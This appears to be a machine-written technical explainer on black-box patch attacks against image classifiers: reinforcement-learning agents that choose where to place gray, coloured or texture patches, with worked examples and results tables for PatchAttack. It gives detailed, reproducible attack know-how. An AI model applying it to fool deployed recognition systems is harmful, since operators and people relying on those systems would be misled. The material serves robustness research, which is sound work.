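# Reinforcement-learning attacks on image models with patches and textures, and their use to measure robustness

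## Background: attacking an image model through its outputs

A patch attack makes an image model give a wrong answer by changing only one or a few small regions of a picture. The patch can be a gray rectangle, a square of animal texture or a printed sticker. Since 2020, several groups have used reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, to choose where to place patches and what pattern to use. These groups study attackers who see only the model's outputs. Some aim to fool the model, while others want to measure how easily it can be fooled.

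An image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 object classes, turns a photograph into 1,000 scores that add up to 1. The class with the highest score is its answer. For a photograph of a goldfinch, 224 pixels on each side, it might give 0.90 to "goldfinch", 0.04 to "bee eater" and very little to anything else. If an attacker pastes a small square over part of the bird, "goldfinch" might drop to 0.30 and "bee eater" rise to 0.45. The answer is then wrong, although any person would still see a goldfinch. The altered picture is an adversarial example, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as an input similar to the original that changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. The classifier under attack is called the victim model.

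### What the attacker may change, see and spend

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack needs a particular wrong answer, such as "toaster". In a model with 1,000 classes, it must raise that class's score above the other 999, so lowering the true class's score is not enough. The remaining rules form the threat model, which defines what the attacker may change, what it may see and what resources it may use.

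Most work on adversarial examples concerns norm-bounded attacks, which may change every pixel but only within a fixed limit. In *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, Mahmood and colleagues (2021) write this limit as ‖x − x_adv‖ₚ ≤ ε, where x is the clean image, x_adv is the altered image and ε is the largest change allowed. When p = 2, the left side is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. When p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single pixel value.

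A patch attack replaces that limit by letting the attacker change pixels by any amount, but only inside the patch. This makes the two kinds of attack hard to compare. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, shifting every value in a 224×224 image by 8/255 is close to invisible and gives an L2 distance of about 12. A 50×50 patch that turns black pixels white leaves 95% of the image untouched but gives an L2 distance of about 87. For patches, a more natural measure of size is the occluded area, the percentage of the image they cover, which is 5% in this example.

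In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, and each such exchange is called a query. NIST calls a black-box attack score-based if the attacker gets the model's scores, and decision-based if the attacker gets only the top label. This difference matters a great deal for a method that learns by trial. If a patch lowers the score for "goldfinch" from 0.90 to 0.60, a score-based attacker can see the progress, but a decision-based attacker still sees "goldfinch" until another class scores higher. The attacker can also train a surrogate model, attack it using gradients, and hope that the result also works on the victim model.

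Queries can cost money and attract notice, so experiments set a query limit. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal within that limit. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have. However, it also reports a case in which real attackers used no optimisation. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples made by simple cropping, masking or blurring.

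### Two early patches

The best-known patch is the sticker in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), a single printable pattern that Brown, Mané and colleagues designed to work in any scene. They pasted a patch into a training image at a random location, size and rotation, and computed the log-probability that the classifier gave to a chosen target class. Then they changed the patch's pixels along the gradient to raise that log-probability, and repeated this over many images. They were looking for the patch p that maximises the average of log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)), where ŷ is the target class and A pastes the patch into image x at location l after a transformation t. The average runs over images, locations and transformations, so the finished patch cannot depend on any one background or position.

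In the demonstration, VGG16, a standard ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. A plain picture of a toaster, tested as a control, was much less effective than the trained patch. Averaging over transformations also helps a patch work outside the computer, where it must remain effective despite the effects of printing, the camera, viewpoint, distance and changing light (*AdvScene*, 2026).

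All of this requires gradients, and the group had trained the sticker on five networks, including VGG16. When they trained a patch on four networks and tested it on a fifth, it still worked but had to be larger. In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) interpreted those results as showing that patches covering less than 10% of the image did not reach a high success rate on the fifth network. An attacker who wants a small patch and has no access to the weights needs to query the victim model.

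Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, covered parts of face photographs with three plain rectangles and searched for the positions and sizes that confused VGG-Face, a face-recognition network. Two opposite corners define each rectangle, so one rectangle takes four numbers and all three take twelve. The covered pixels are always set to zero. In networks whose inputs are first normalised, zero is a middle gray, which is why later papers describe the patches as gray.

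The search uses Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a method for drawing samples from a distribution that can be evaluated at any given point but not sampled directly. To weight each placement, the search subtracts the true class's score from one and multiplies the result by a factor that favours small rectangles. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw a random placement, query the classifier and compute the weight.
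2. Nudge all twelve numbers by small random amounts (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5), query again and compute the new weight.
3. Divide the new weight by the old one. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the new placement. If it is smaller, move there with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay put.
4. Go back to step 2, for 1,000 rounds in all.

Suppose that the current rectangles leave the true class at 0.90 and the nudged ones leave it at 0.80, with the same area covered. The weight doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, and the walk moves. From the second placement back to the first the ratio is 0.5, so the walk accepts that step half the time. These occasional steps in the wrong direction let it escape from a spot that is only slightly better than its surroundings. In the long run it visits placements in proportion to their weights. (The full acceptance rule also corrects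 for nudges that are likelier in one direction than in the other, but with a symmetric bell curve the correction cancels.)

The stated constant in the recipe's factor for small rectangles looks wrong. The factor is exp(−O/σ²), where O is the number of covered pixels. With the stated σ = 2,000, blacking out an entire 224×224 image would lower the weight by only about 1%, which is hardly a penalty. The 2,000 may have been meant as σ², in which case covering 1% of the image lowers the weight by about 22%. Anyone who reuses the method has to choose this constant, and it probably strongly affects how large the rectangles grow.

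Fawzi and Frossard wanted to measure robustness and did not present their work as an attack. They defined robustness as the average score a classifier gives to the true class when disturbances come from a chosen distribution, and they built the sampler to find failures that this average hides. One of their handwritten-digit classifiers averaged 0.96 under mild geometric distortion, but the sampler found fairly small distortions that made it read a 2 as a 7, an 8 or a 3. On faces, small rectangles were enough to make VGG-Face identify Daniel Craig as Anna Gunn, and in many cases a box over the nose was sufficient. Yang and colleagues later adopted the procedure as a baseline and named it Hastings Patch Attack (HPA), the name still used today.

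### Why place and texture suit a search without gradients

A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, but twelve numbers can describe three rectangles, and a patch cut from a ready-made texture needs only a position, the index of the texture and the spot from which to cut it. This space is small enough to explore by trial. The choices are also discrete, since coordinates are whole numbers and there are no intermediate textures between one index and the next, so even an attacker with the model's weights could not simply follow a gradient from one texture to another.

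A patch's position alone can greatly affect whether it fools a classifier. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) pasted ready-made patches, with their patterns unchanged, at closely spaced positions across ImageNet images. They attacked ResNet-50, another common classifier. A 50×50-pixel patch designed to be classified as a plate fooled the model on 39% of images when placed at random, but 84% of images had at least one position where it succeeded. When the patch was shrunk to 10×10 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, 69% of images still had such a position.

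The best-position figures count an image as fooled if any one of up to 12,544 positions works, which is a generous test. The group also reports about 110 million runs of the classifier, under 1% of what its full design would require, so the figures must come from a subset of the images or positions. Even so, the gap between 39% and 84% is large. Placing the patch where a separate segmentation model is most confident of an object requires no queries and reached 46%, which leaves a lot of room for a search to improve on it.

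The attacker then needs a search method. Random search tries changes to a placement and keeps those that help the attack, while Metropolis-Hastings sampling sometimes also keeps a change that hurts it. Both methods start each trial from a stored placement and make no use of most of the information from earlier queries. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a probability distribution over placements after each batch of queries.

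### Reinforcement learning, with one update by hand

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the general setting as an agent interacting with an environment. The agent is in a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is its rule for picking actions, which here gives a probability for each possible action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected total reward. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

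In a patch attack, the environment is the image and the victim model. The agent's actions are a series of choices, such as the patch's horizontal coordinate, vertical coordinate and texture, and the state is the choices made so far. After the last choice, the attacker pastes the patch onto the image, queries the model once and converts the output into a reward. This is a much simpler problem than learning to play a game because episodes are very short and the victim model returns an output only at the end.

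A policy gradient method improves the policy directly. If π(a) is the probability of action a and r(a) is its reward, the expected reward is the sum of π(a) × r(a) over all actions. Only π depends on the agent's parameters, so the gradient is the sum of r(a) × ∇π(a). Because ∇π(a) equals π(a) × ∇log π(a), this sum equals the average of r(a) × ∇log π(a) over actions drawn from the policy, which the agent can estimate by sampling actions and observing their rewards. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that this estimate doesn't need the gradient of the function that produces the reward. The agent can therefore treat the victim model as a black box, using only its outputs to compute the reward.

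*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) named this family of methods REINFORCE. For a choice between two actions, the rule is short enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a policy can put a patch on either the left or the right of the goldfinch photograph. One parameter, w, sets the probability of choosing the left, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). It starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. The reward is the natural logarithm of one minus the true class's score, as in PatchAttack's untargeted attacks but without the area penalty. A patch on the left lowers the goldfinch score to 0.18, so the reward is ln 0.82, or about −0.2. A patch on the right leaves the score at 0.90, so the reward is ln 0.10, or about −2.3. The baseline b, which is subtracted from each reward, is the mean of these two rewards, −1.25.

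The rule changes w by α × (r − b) × (y − p), where α is the learning rate (1 in this example) and y is 1 for "left" and 0 for "right".

| Sampled action | r − b | y − p | Change in w |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | +1.05 | +0.5 | +0.525 |
| right | −1.05 | −0.5 | +0.525 |

Whichever action the policy draws, w rises to 0.525 and the probability of "left" rises from 0.50 to about 0.63. A good result on the left and a bad result on the right both make "left" more likely.

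Without the baseline, the same update varies widely with the action drawn. Drawing "left" gives a change of −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1, and the probability of the better action falls to about 0.475 because its reward is negative. Drawing "right" gives a change of +1.15, and that probability rises to 0.76. The average of the two changes is still 0.525. A baseline does not change the average update but reduces the variation around it, in this example to zero. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that adding a constant to every reward has no effect on average because a policy's probabilities always add up to 1. Williams requires that the baseline not depend on the action just drawn. In practice the agent does not know both rewards in advance, so a running average of past rewards is a common substitute.

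When an episode involves several choices, the rule sums the ∇log π terms over all steps and multiplies the sum by the final reward minus the baseline, so every choice gets the same credit. If a good horizontal coordinate is sampled with a bad vertical one, both become less likely. Telling the two apart takes more episodes, each of which uses a query.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) contrasts policy-based methods, which adjust the policy itself, with value-based ones such as Q-learning. In Q-learning, the agent learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. After each step, it moves its prediction towards the reward it received plus the highest prediction for the next state. A deep Q-network, or DQN, makes these predictions with a neural network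 because a table of every possible state would be far too large. It trains on stored past steps as well as new ones. In the goldfinch example, the two predictions would settle near −0.2 and −2.3, and the agent would go left. Because a DQN has to compare every available action to find the best, it is better suited to a short list of moves, such as shifting a patch a few pixels up or down, than to a free choice among thousands of positions.

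## PatchAttack: how the agent chooses place and texture

A patch can go almost anywhere in an image, so Yang and colleagues train PatchAttack's agent with a policy gradient. Their Monochrome Patch Attack (MPA) covers parts of the image with plain rectangles. Their Texture-based Patch Attack (TPA) reuses most of MPA's method but pastes in squares cut from a library of synthetic textures. TPA's success rate on ImageNet was above 99%.

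### Drawing the rectangles

Yang and colleagues' MPA has two variants. MPA_Gray uses the same gray rectangles as Fawzi and Frossard's search, so the agent chooses only four coordinates for each of C rectangles, or 4C values in all. With three rectangles on a 224×224 image, there are about 10²⁸ possible combinations. In MPA_RGB, the agent also chooses a red, a green and a blue value for each rectangle, which makes 7C values, or 21 for three rectangles.

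The policy is a neural network made of an LSTM and a fully connected layer. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. PatchAttack follows the design in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which used it to choose lighting and camera positions for rendered objects.

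At the first step, the fully connected layer turns the hidden state into one number for each possible value of the first coordinate. A function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The program draws a coordinate from this distribution and feeds it back into the LSTM, which updates the hidden state. The updated state then gives the probabilities for the second coordinate, and the process continues until the program has drawn all 4C. The probability of the whole sequence, P, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

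P = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × … × P(a₄C | a₁, …, a₄C₋₁)

Each choice can thus depend on the earlier ones, which matters for placement. Suppose a patch works either over the goldfinch's head, near the top left, or over its tail, near the bottom right. A policy with a separate distribution for each coordinate could learn to favor left and right equally, and top and bottom equally. Half its draws would then land in the top right or bottom left, where there are only leaves. An LSTM can avoid this by making "top" likely after "left" and unlikely after "right".

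Yang and colleagues write the policy as a function of the image, the victim model and the agent's earlier choices. The image and model stay fixed while an agent trains, so only the earlier choices change from one step to the next. Their code is public, but the paper doesn't give the network's sizes. Shu and colleagues used a hidden state of 30 numbers, 32 draws per update and a learning rate of 0.001, which seems a sensible starting point for rebuilding the attack.

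### The reward and the loss

Once the agent has drawn all the coordinates, the attacker grays out the rectangles, queries the victim model and computes the reward r:

- untargeted attack: r = ln(1 − y) − A/σ²
- targeted attack: r = ln y′ − A/σ²

Here y is the true class's score, y′ is the target class's score, A is the area the patches cover, and σ sets how heavily the area counts.

The logarithm in the untargeted reward gives the agent a strong signal from the first small drops in a very confident prediction, when the label is still far from changing. Without the area penalty, lowering the goldfinch score from 0.99 to 0.90 raises the reward by 2.30. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.20 raises the reward from ln 0.10 = −2.30 to ln 0.80 = −0.22, a gain of 2.08. A further drop from 0.20 to 0.02 adds only 0.20.

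The reward measures the true class's score, so the attacker has to check separately whether the label has changed. The label can change while the true class still scores 0.45, if another class scores 0.46. In principle, it can also stay the same when the true class scores only 0.20, if the remaining 0.80 is divided among the other 999 classes so that each scores below 0.20.

The logarithm is even more useful in a targeted attack. A rise in the target class's score from 0.00001 to 0.001 is tiny on the raw scale, but it increases the reward by 4.6. The attacker therefore needs precise scores. A service that rounds to two decimals would return 0.00 for most target classes at the start, and ln 0 has no finite value.

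The paper gives no value for σ, which sets how strongly the reward penalizes patch area. With σ² = 2,000 and A counted in pixels, covering another 1% of a 224×224 image lowers the reward by 0.25. If the true class is at 0.90, the extra area increases the total reward only if it brings the score below about 0.87. If the true class is already at 0.20, the same extra area can't increase the total reward, because ln(1 − y) can rise by at most 0.22. A patch under this penalty would grow quickly while the classifier was confident and stop growing soon after the label changed. A larger σ would let it grow further.

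This untargeted reward is the logarithm of the weight (1 − y) × exp(−A/σ²) in Fawzi and Frossard's sampler. With the same σ, the sampler and the MPA agent rank all placements in the same order. They differ only in how they search. In Yang and colleagues' own comparison, the agent needed fewer queries.

In their survey, Mahmood and Rathbun give a different untargeted reward, ln(y′ − y), where y′ is the score of some wrong class. This can't be right as a training signal, because y′ − y is negative until the wrong class outscores the true one, and a negative number has no real logarithm. The agent would get no reward until the attack had already succeeded.

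The agent's loss is

L = −r × ln P

Gradient descent on this loss gives the REINFORCE rule. Neither reward can be positive, because no score exceeds 1 and the area penalty can only reduce a reward. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline.

The early-stopping rule ends training when the change in ln r, averaged over three consecutive iterations, drops below 0.0001. But r as defined above is negative, so ln r is undefined. Presumably r here means the quantity inside the logarithm in that definition, such as 1 − y, so training stops when the log-reward levels off.

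### Why a plain patch rarely produces a chosen label

A gray rectangle removes information from the image and adds almost none. This is enough for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack must add evidence for a specific wrong class.

Suppose that the model assigns a clean photograph probabilities of 0.90 for "goldfinch", 0.04 for "bee eater" and 0.00001 for "lionfish", and that a rectangle removes all the evidence for "goldfinch" without affecting anything else. The goldfinch score falls to nearly zero, so an untargeted attack succeeds. Softmax spreads the probability over the remaining classes in the same proportions as before, so each rises tenfold. "Bee eater" rises to 0.40 and probably wins, but "lionfish" reaches only 0.0001, so an attack targeting "lionfish" is still far from succeeding.

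Real patches are not this simple. A rectangle's edges and corners might be weak evidence for a class such as "envelope", and covering a bird may leave a branch or a flower visible that supports some other class. The attack can therefore reach a few target classes. In Yang and colleagues' targeted tests, coloured rectangles produced the chosen label on only about a quarter of the images.

Colour adds a little information, and in untargeted attacks the coloured patches needed less area than the gray ones. Yang and colleagues took this as a reason to try richer patterns. They prepared the patterns in advance and had the agent choose among them, because a 45×45 patch has 6,075 colour values, far more than an agent could learn one at a time within a reasonable number of queries.

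### Describing a texture with a Gram matrix

To prepare those patterns, Yang and colleagues needed a numerical description of how a surface looks, such as a lionfish's, that doesn't depend on where the fish is in the picture. They took it from *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015), which uses features from VGG19, an image classifier with 16 convolutional layers in five blocks.

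A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. Each filter gives a high number wherever its pattern occurs, and the resulting grid of numbers is a feature map. The patterns are simple in early layers, such as an edge or a patch of colour, and more complex in later ones. If a layer has N filters and each map has M positions, all its responses fit in a table F with N rows and M columns.

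The Gram matrix G of that layer has one entry for each pair of filters. To get the entry for filters i and j, multiply their responses at each position and add up the products:

G_ij = Σₖ F_ik × F_jk

Here is a tiny example with two filters, one for orange and one for dark stripes, and four positions in the image.

| Picture | Orange responses | Stripe responses | Orange × orange | Stripe × stripe | Orange × stripe |
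|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Pictures A and B have the same Gram matrix, with rows (8, 4) and (4, 2), although their striped orange areas are in different places. Picture C has as much orange and as many stripes, but the two never occur together, so the entry for the pair is 0. The matrix records which features occur together but not where, which suits a texture because any piece of it should look much the same.

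Gatys and colleagues also showed how to generate an image from the matrices. They passed random noise through VGG19, compared its Gram matrices with those of the original texture, and repeatedly adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to reduce the squared difference. When they matched layers up to the fourth block, the results were almost indistinguishable from the original for many natural textures. The method sometimes failed on very regular patterns such as brick walls.

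### Building the texture dictionary

Training photographs contain backgrounds, so a texture made from a whole photograph of a lionfish would be partly coral and water. Yang and colleagues remove the background using a heat map that shows which parts of an image raise a network's score for a given class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced this heat map.

The heat map is the weighted sum α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …, with negative values set to zero, where A₁, A₂ and so on are the feature maps from a late convolutional layer. Each weight α is the gradient of the class's score (before softmax) with respect to the values in that map, averaged over all positions. A large positive weight means that stronger responses in that map would raise the class's score. For VGG's last convolutional layer, the heat map is a 14×14 grid, so each cell corresponds to 16×16 pixels of a 224×224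 photograph.

For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Yang and colleagues build the textures as follows.

1. Compute the Grad-CAM heat map of every training photograph from the fifth block of VGG19, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Mask out every part of the photograph where the heat is 0.8 or lower. This is a strict threshold, and it keeps only the regions that matter most for the class.
2. Pass the masked photograph through VGG19 and compute the Gram matrices of the second convolutional layer in each of the first four blocks. Flatten the four matrices and join them into one long vector. These layers have 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters, so the vector has 348,160 entries.
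3. Sort the vectors of the class into 30 clusters with k-means. This algorithm starts from 30 centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. Keep the 30 final centres.
4. For each centre, generate a texture image from random noise by minimising λ(Ḡ − G_t)², where Ḡ is the centre, G_t is the vector of the image so far and λ is 1,000,000. Run 10,000 iterations with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, at a starting learning rate of 0.01.

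Yang and colleagues also change how VGG19 shrinks its feature maps between blocks, which matters for anyone repeating this. VGG19 normally keeps the largest value in each 2×2 square, but they use the average of the four values instead. Gatys and colleagues had found that averaging gives slightly cleaner textures.

ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, so each of a class's 30 clusters averages about 43. A cluster's centre is the average of its photographs' Gram vectors and usually matches no single photograph. Yang and colleagues averaged the vectors to make the textures more general, and split each class into clusters to keep some variety, since photographs of one class can show quite different surfaces.

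The dictionary has 30,000 texture images. Making each one takes 10,000 iterations, so the whole dictionary requires 300 million forward and backward passes through VGG19. The attacker does this only once, without querying the victim model.

Building the texture dictionary requires things a strict black-box attacker might not have: knowledge of which classes the victim model uses, labelled photographs of those classes, and a trained network to extract features. Yang and colleagues had all of this, since their victim models were trained on the same ImageNet photographs that supplied the textures. They left VGG networks out of the tests so that any success would show that the textures also work on other architectures. To attack a private classifier with unusual categories, the attacker would first have to collect photographs and build a new dictionary.

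PatchAttack's textures only have to match the feature statistics of real photographs in VGG19. They don't have to fool VGG19, so it isn't an ordinary surrogate model, and the textures are less likely to depend on its peculiarities. Yang and colleagues also built a dictionary of patches optimised against VGG19, and those patches worked poorly on other networks. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe most earlier black-box patch attacks as transferred from a surrogate and name PatchAttack as the exception.

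### What the textures tell a classifier

Gatys and colleagues provide some evidence that a Gram matrix, which discards the position of every feature, contains enough information to identify an object. They trained a linear classifier to name ImageNet objects from the Gram matrix of VGG19's last pooling layer alone. The correct class was among its top five answers for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for the full network.

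PatchAttack, however, takes its textures from earlier layers, and Gatys and colleagues found that object identity was harder to read from those. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) clustered the Gram matrices of 5,640 texture photographs in each of 12 networks. People had sorted the photographs into 47 classes, such as "striped" and "woven". As in the Gatys study, deeper layers generally did better, here by producing clusters closer to the human classes, but even the best clusters captured only about 2.7 of a possible 5.5 bits about those classes. So the 30 lionfish clusters may not correspond to 30 surfaces that a person would tell apart. This matters little for an attack, as long as the victim model's score for "lionfish" goes up.

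The word "texture" may also be misleading here. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that convolutional classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, which is a popular explanation for the power of textured patches. They suppressed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a standard ResNet-50 kept. It kept 80% after they smoothed away fine texture, but only 28% after they cut the image into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape.

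Burgert and colleagues also point out that the textures in earlier experiments, made by a closely related method called style transfer, still contained colour and pieces of outline. PatchAttack's textures probably do too. When Gatys and colleagues applied their synthesis method to an ordinary photograph of an object, it scrambled the overall layout but kept small regions intact. A lionfish texture is therefore likely to include recognisable bits of striped fin, which may raise the lionfish score more than the surface pattern does.

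### Placing textured patches one at a time

In TPA, the agent makes five choices for each patch: the patch's horizontal and vertical position in the photograph, the index of the texture image, and the horizontal and vertical position in that texture from which to cut the square. The policy network and the loss are the same as in MPA. In a targeted attack, the agent chooses only from the target class's 30 textures. Yang and colleagues define the texture index within the target class's category and don't say which category supplies the textures in an untargeted attack, so anyone rebuilding the attack from the paper has to decide this or consult the code.

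The attacker fixes the patch size beforehand. In the paper's notation, TPA_N4_4% allows up to four square patches, each covering 4% of the image, or about 45×45 pixels on a 224×224 image. Because the agent can't enlarge a patch, the area penalty is no longer necessary, and the reward reduces to ln(1 − y) or ln y′. Fixing the size also caps the total occluded area, at 16% in this case, whereas MPA has no such cap.

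The other large change is that TPA trains a separate agent for each patch. The first agent looks for the best place for one patch. If the attack has not succeeded when that agent finishes, its patch stays on the image and a new agent does the same for a second patch. This continues until the attack succeeds or reaches the maximum number of patches.

PatchAttack probably chooses patches one after another to make the search smaller. If the texture images are also 224 pixels wide, a 45×45 patch has 180 × 180 positions in the photograph, 30 textures and 180 × 180 places to cut from, or about 3 × 10¹⁰ combinations. Choosing four patches together would give about 10⁴² combinations, while choosing them one after another means searching a space of 3 × 10¹⁰ at most four times. However, no later agent can move an earlier patch, even if a different first patch would have worked better with the second.

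### One photograph from start to finish

This example reuses the goldfinch photograph, with ResNet-50 as the victim model, "lionfish" as the target class and a limit of ten patches, each covering 4% of the image. The scores are invented to show the arithmetic. The clean photograph has a lionfish score of 0.00001, which gives a reward of −11.5.

The first agent starts with no useful preferences. One of its draws might put the patch's top left corner at column 60 and row 90, and fill the patch with the square that starts at column 12 and row 140 of lionfish texture 17. The attacker cuts out that square, pastes it onto the photograph, submits the result and reads the lionfish score. Suppose the agent updates its weights after three such draws, using their mean reward of −5.45 as the baseline.

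| Position of the patch | Lionfish score | Reward, ln y′ | Reward minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the leaves | 0.001 | −6.91 | −1.46 |
| On the wing | 0.004 | −5.52 | −0.07 |
| On the head | 0.020 | −3.91 | +1.54 |

The update raises the probability of the five choices that put a patch on the head, lowers the probability of the five that put one on the leaves, and barely changes the probability of those that put one on the wing. These draws don't yet show whether the head or the particular texture made the difference.

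After several hundred draws, most of the agent's placements are on or near the head. The best one raises the lionfish score to 0.15, but the goldfinch score is still 0.60 and the reward has stopped improving. The attacker leaves that patch in place and starts a second agent with new weights. This agent begins with a much higher reward than the first did, ln 0.15 = −1.90, because the photograph already has one patch. It finds a spot on the wing that raises the lionfish score to 0.52 and lowers the goldfinch score to 0.21. "Lionfish" is now the top label, so the attack stops. The two patches cover 8% of the image, or less if they overlap.

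Each draw during training takes one query, so the attack's query count is the total made while training its agents. If the first agent made 900 queries and the second made 400, the attack used 1,300. In many other uses of reinforcement learning, a long training phase comes first and the trained agent then acts with little further computation. PatchAttack has no second phase, because an agent has no further use once it finds a placement that works.

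PatchAttack trains new agents from scratch for each photograph. They can reuse the texture dictionary, but not what earlier agents learned about the victim model, such as that patches on an animal's head tend to work well. Yang and colleagues allow up to 10,000 queries per image for an untargeted attack and 50,000 for a targeted one, so a test on 1,000 photographs could take up to 10 million untargeted or 50 million targeted queries.

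## PatchAttack's results on classifiers and defences

The textured attack used only a small part of these budgets. Yang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set, against ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ResNeXt-50 and MobileNetV2. All four are convolutional networks that were standard in 2020, so the results apply to that generation of classifiers. The table gives the figures for ResNet-50.

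| Attack on ResNet-50 | Goal reached | Mean area covered | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Untargeted** | | | |
| HPA, gray rectangles | 99.6% | 18.05% | 10,000 |
| MPA, gray rectangles | 100% | 6.57% | 9,659 |
| MPA, coloured rectangles | 100% | 5.41% | 9,681 |
| TPA, up to four 4% patches | 99.7% | 5.06% | 1,137 |
| TPA, up to eight 2% patches | 99.7% | 3.10% | 983 |
| **Targeted** | | | |
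| HPA, gray rectangles | 23.2% | 71.54% | 50,000 |
| MPA, coloured rectangles | 25.9% | 18.45% | 28,361 |
| TPA, up to ten 2% patches | 97.6% | 7.80% | 15,728 |
| TPA, up to ten 4% patches | 99.7% | 9.97% | 8,643 |
| TPA, up to ten 10% patches | 100% | 15.36% | 3,747 |

In the untargeted rows, the first column is the share of images that ResNet-50 mislabelled by the end of the attack, including the 27% it got wrong beforehand. Textured patches changed the label of all but three of the 728 images it had first labelled correctly, a success rate of 99.6%.

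Every untargeted attack nearly always succeeded, so the attacks differed mainly in how much of the image they covered. The best textured attack covered 3.10% on average, equivalent to one 39×39-pixel square, while Fawzi and Frossard's sampler (HPA) covered almost six times as much. Results on the other three networks were similar. In targeted attacks, the plain rectangles mostly failed. HPA covered nearly three quarters of the image but produced the chosen label less than a quarter of the time.

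The query counts are harder to compare. HPA always draws 10,000 samples and keeps the best one, so its query count is always 10,000. MPA's area penalty probably makes it spend many queries shrinking rectangles that already fool the classifier, while TPA's patches have a fixed size. The drop from about 9,700 queries to 983 therefore overstates how much faster textures make the search. Counting queries until the label first changed would be fairer, but the paper doesn't give that count for the plain rectangles. HPA's sampler also did much better once it could choose from the same textures as TPA.

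### Larger patches save queries in targeted attacks

In a targeted attack, the attacker can use fewer queries by covering more of the image. Increasing the patch size from 2% to 10% roughly doubled the covered area, from 7.80% to 15.36%, and cut the queries by about three quarters.

Most of the saving comes from training fewer agents, since each patch needs its own. Dividing the mean area by the patch size gives roughly 3.9 patches per image at the 2% size, 2.5 at 4% and 1.5 at 10%, though overlapping patches would make the true counts slightly higher. Each patch took roughly 4,000, 3,500 and 2,400 queries respectively, so larger patches also needed less searching, presumably because they hide more of the original object and hold more of the target class's pattern.

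This trade-off disappears in untargeted attacks, where 2% patches covered less area and took fewer queries than 4% patches. They covered less because many photographs need only one patch, and one 4% patch already covers 4% of the image. Yang and colleagues don't explain why the smaller patches also took fewer queries.

### Patches trained on VGG19 barely transfer

An attacker could avoid all these queries by training a patch on a surrogate model and using it unchanged on the target model. Yang and colleagues tried this by training a patch on VGG19 for each of the 1,000 classes, using the gradient method of Brown and colleagues. Each patch covered 8.95% of the image, close to the area the textured attack needed to produce a chosen label.

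| Victim model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Chosen label produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | not given | 0.2% | 98.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.8% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.1% | 57.8% | 1.7% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 76.2% | 65.3% | 0.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.8% | 56.0% | 0.1% |

The patches almost always produced the chosen label on VGG19 but almost never did on the other networks. They still lowered the other networks' accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points, though some of that loss may come simply from covering 9% of the image.

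Yang and colleagues conclude that the gradient-trained patches are overfitted to VGG19 and that their own texture dictionary is better designed. The first conclusion seems right for patches trained on a single network. The second doesn't follow from this test, because the agent used thousands of queries to fit textures to each photograph and victim model, while the paper describes no such search for the VGG19 patches. Placement alone could explain part of the gap, since it mattered so much for the unchanged patches in Kimhi and colleagues' experiments. A direct comparison would give both dictionaries to the same agent.

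### Feature Denoising and Local Gradients Smoothing

Yang and colleagues also attacked three networks with some form of defence, and only one of those defences was meant for patches.

Feature Denoising, from 2019, was designed to defend against norm-bounded attacks. It combines layers that smooth a network's feature maps with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered by an attack. It works fairly well against such attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a white-box attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient while staying within a norm limit. The network kept 55.7% accuracy after 10 PGD steps and 45.5% after 100.

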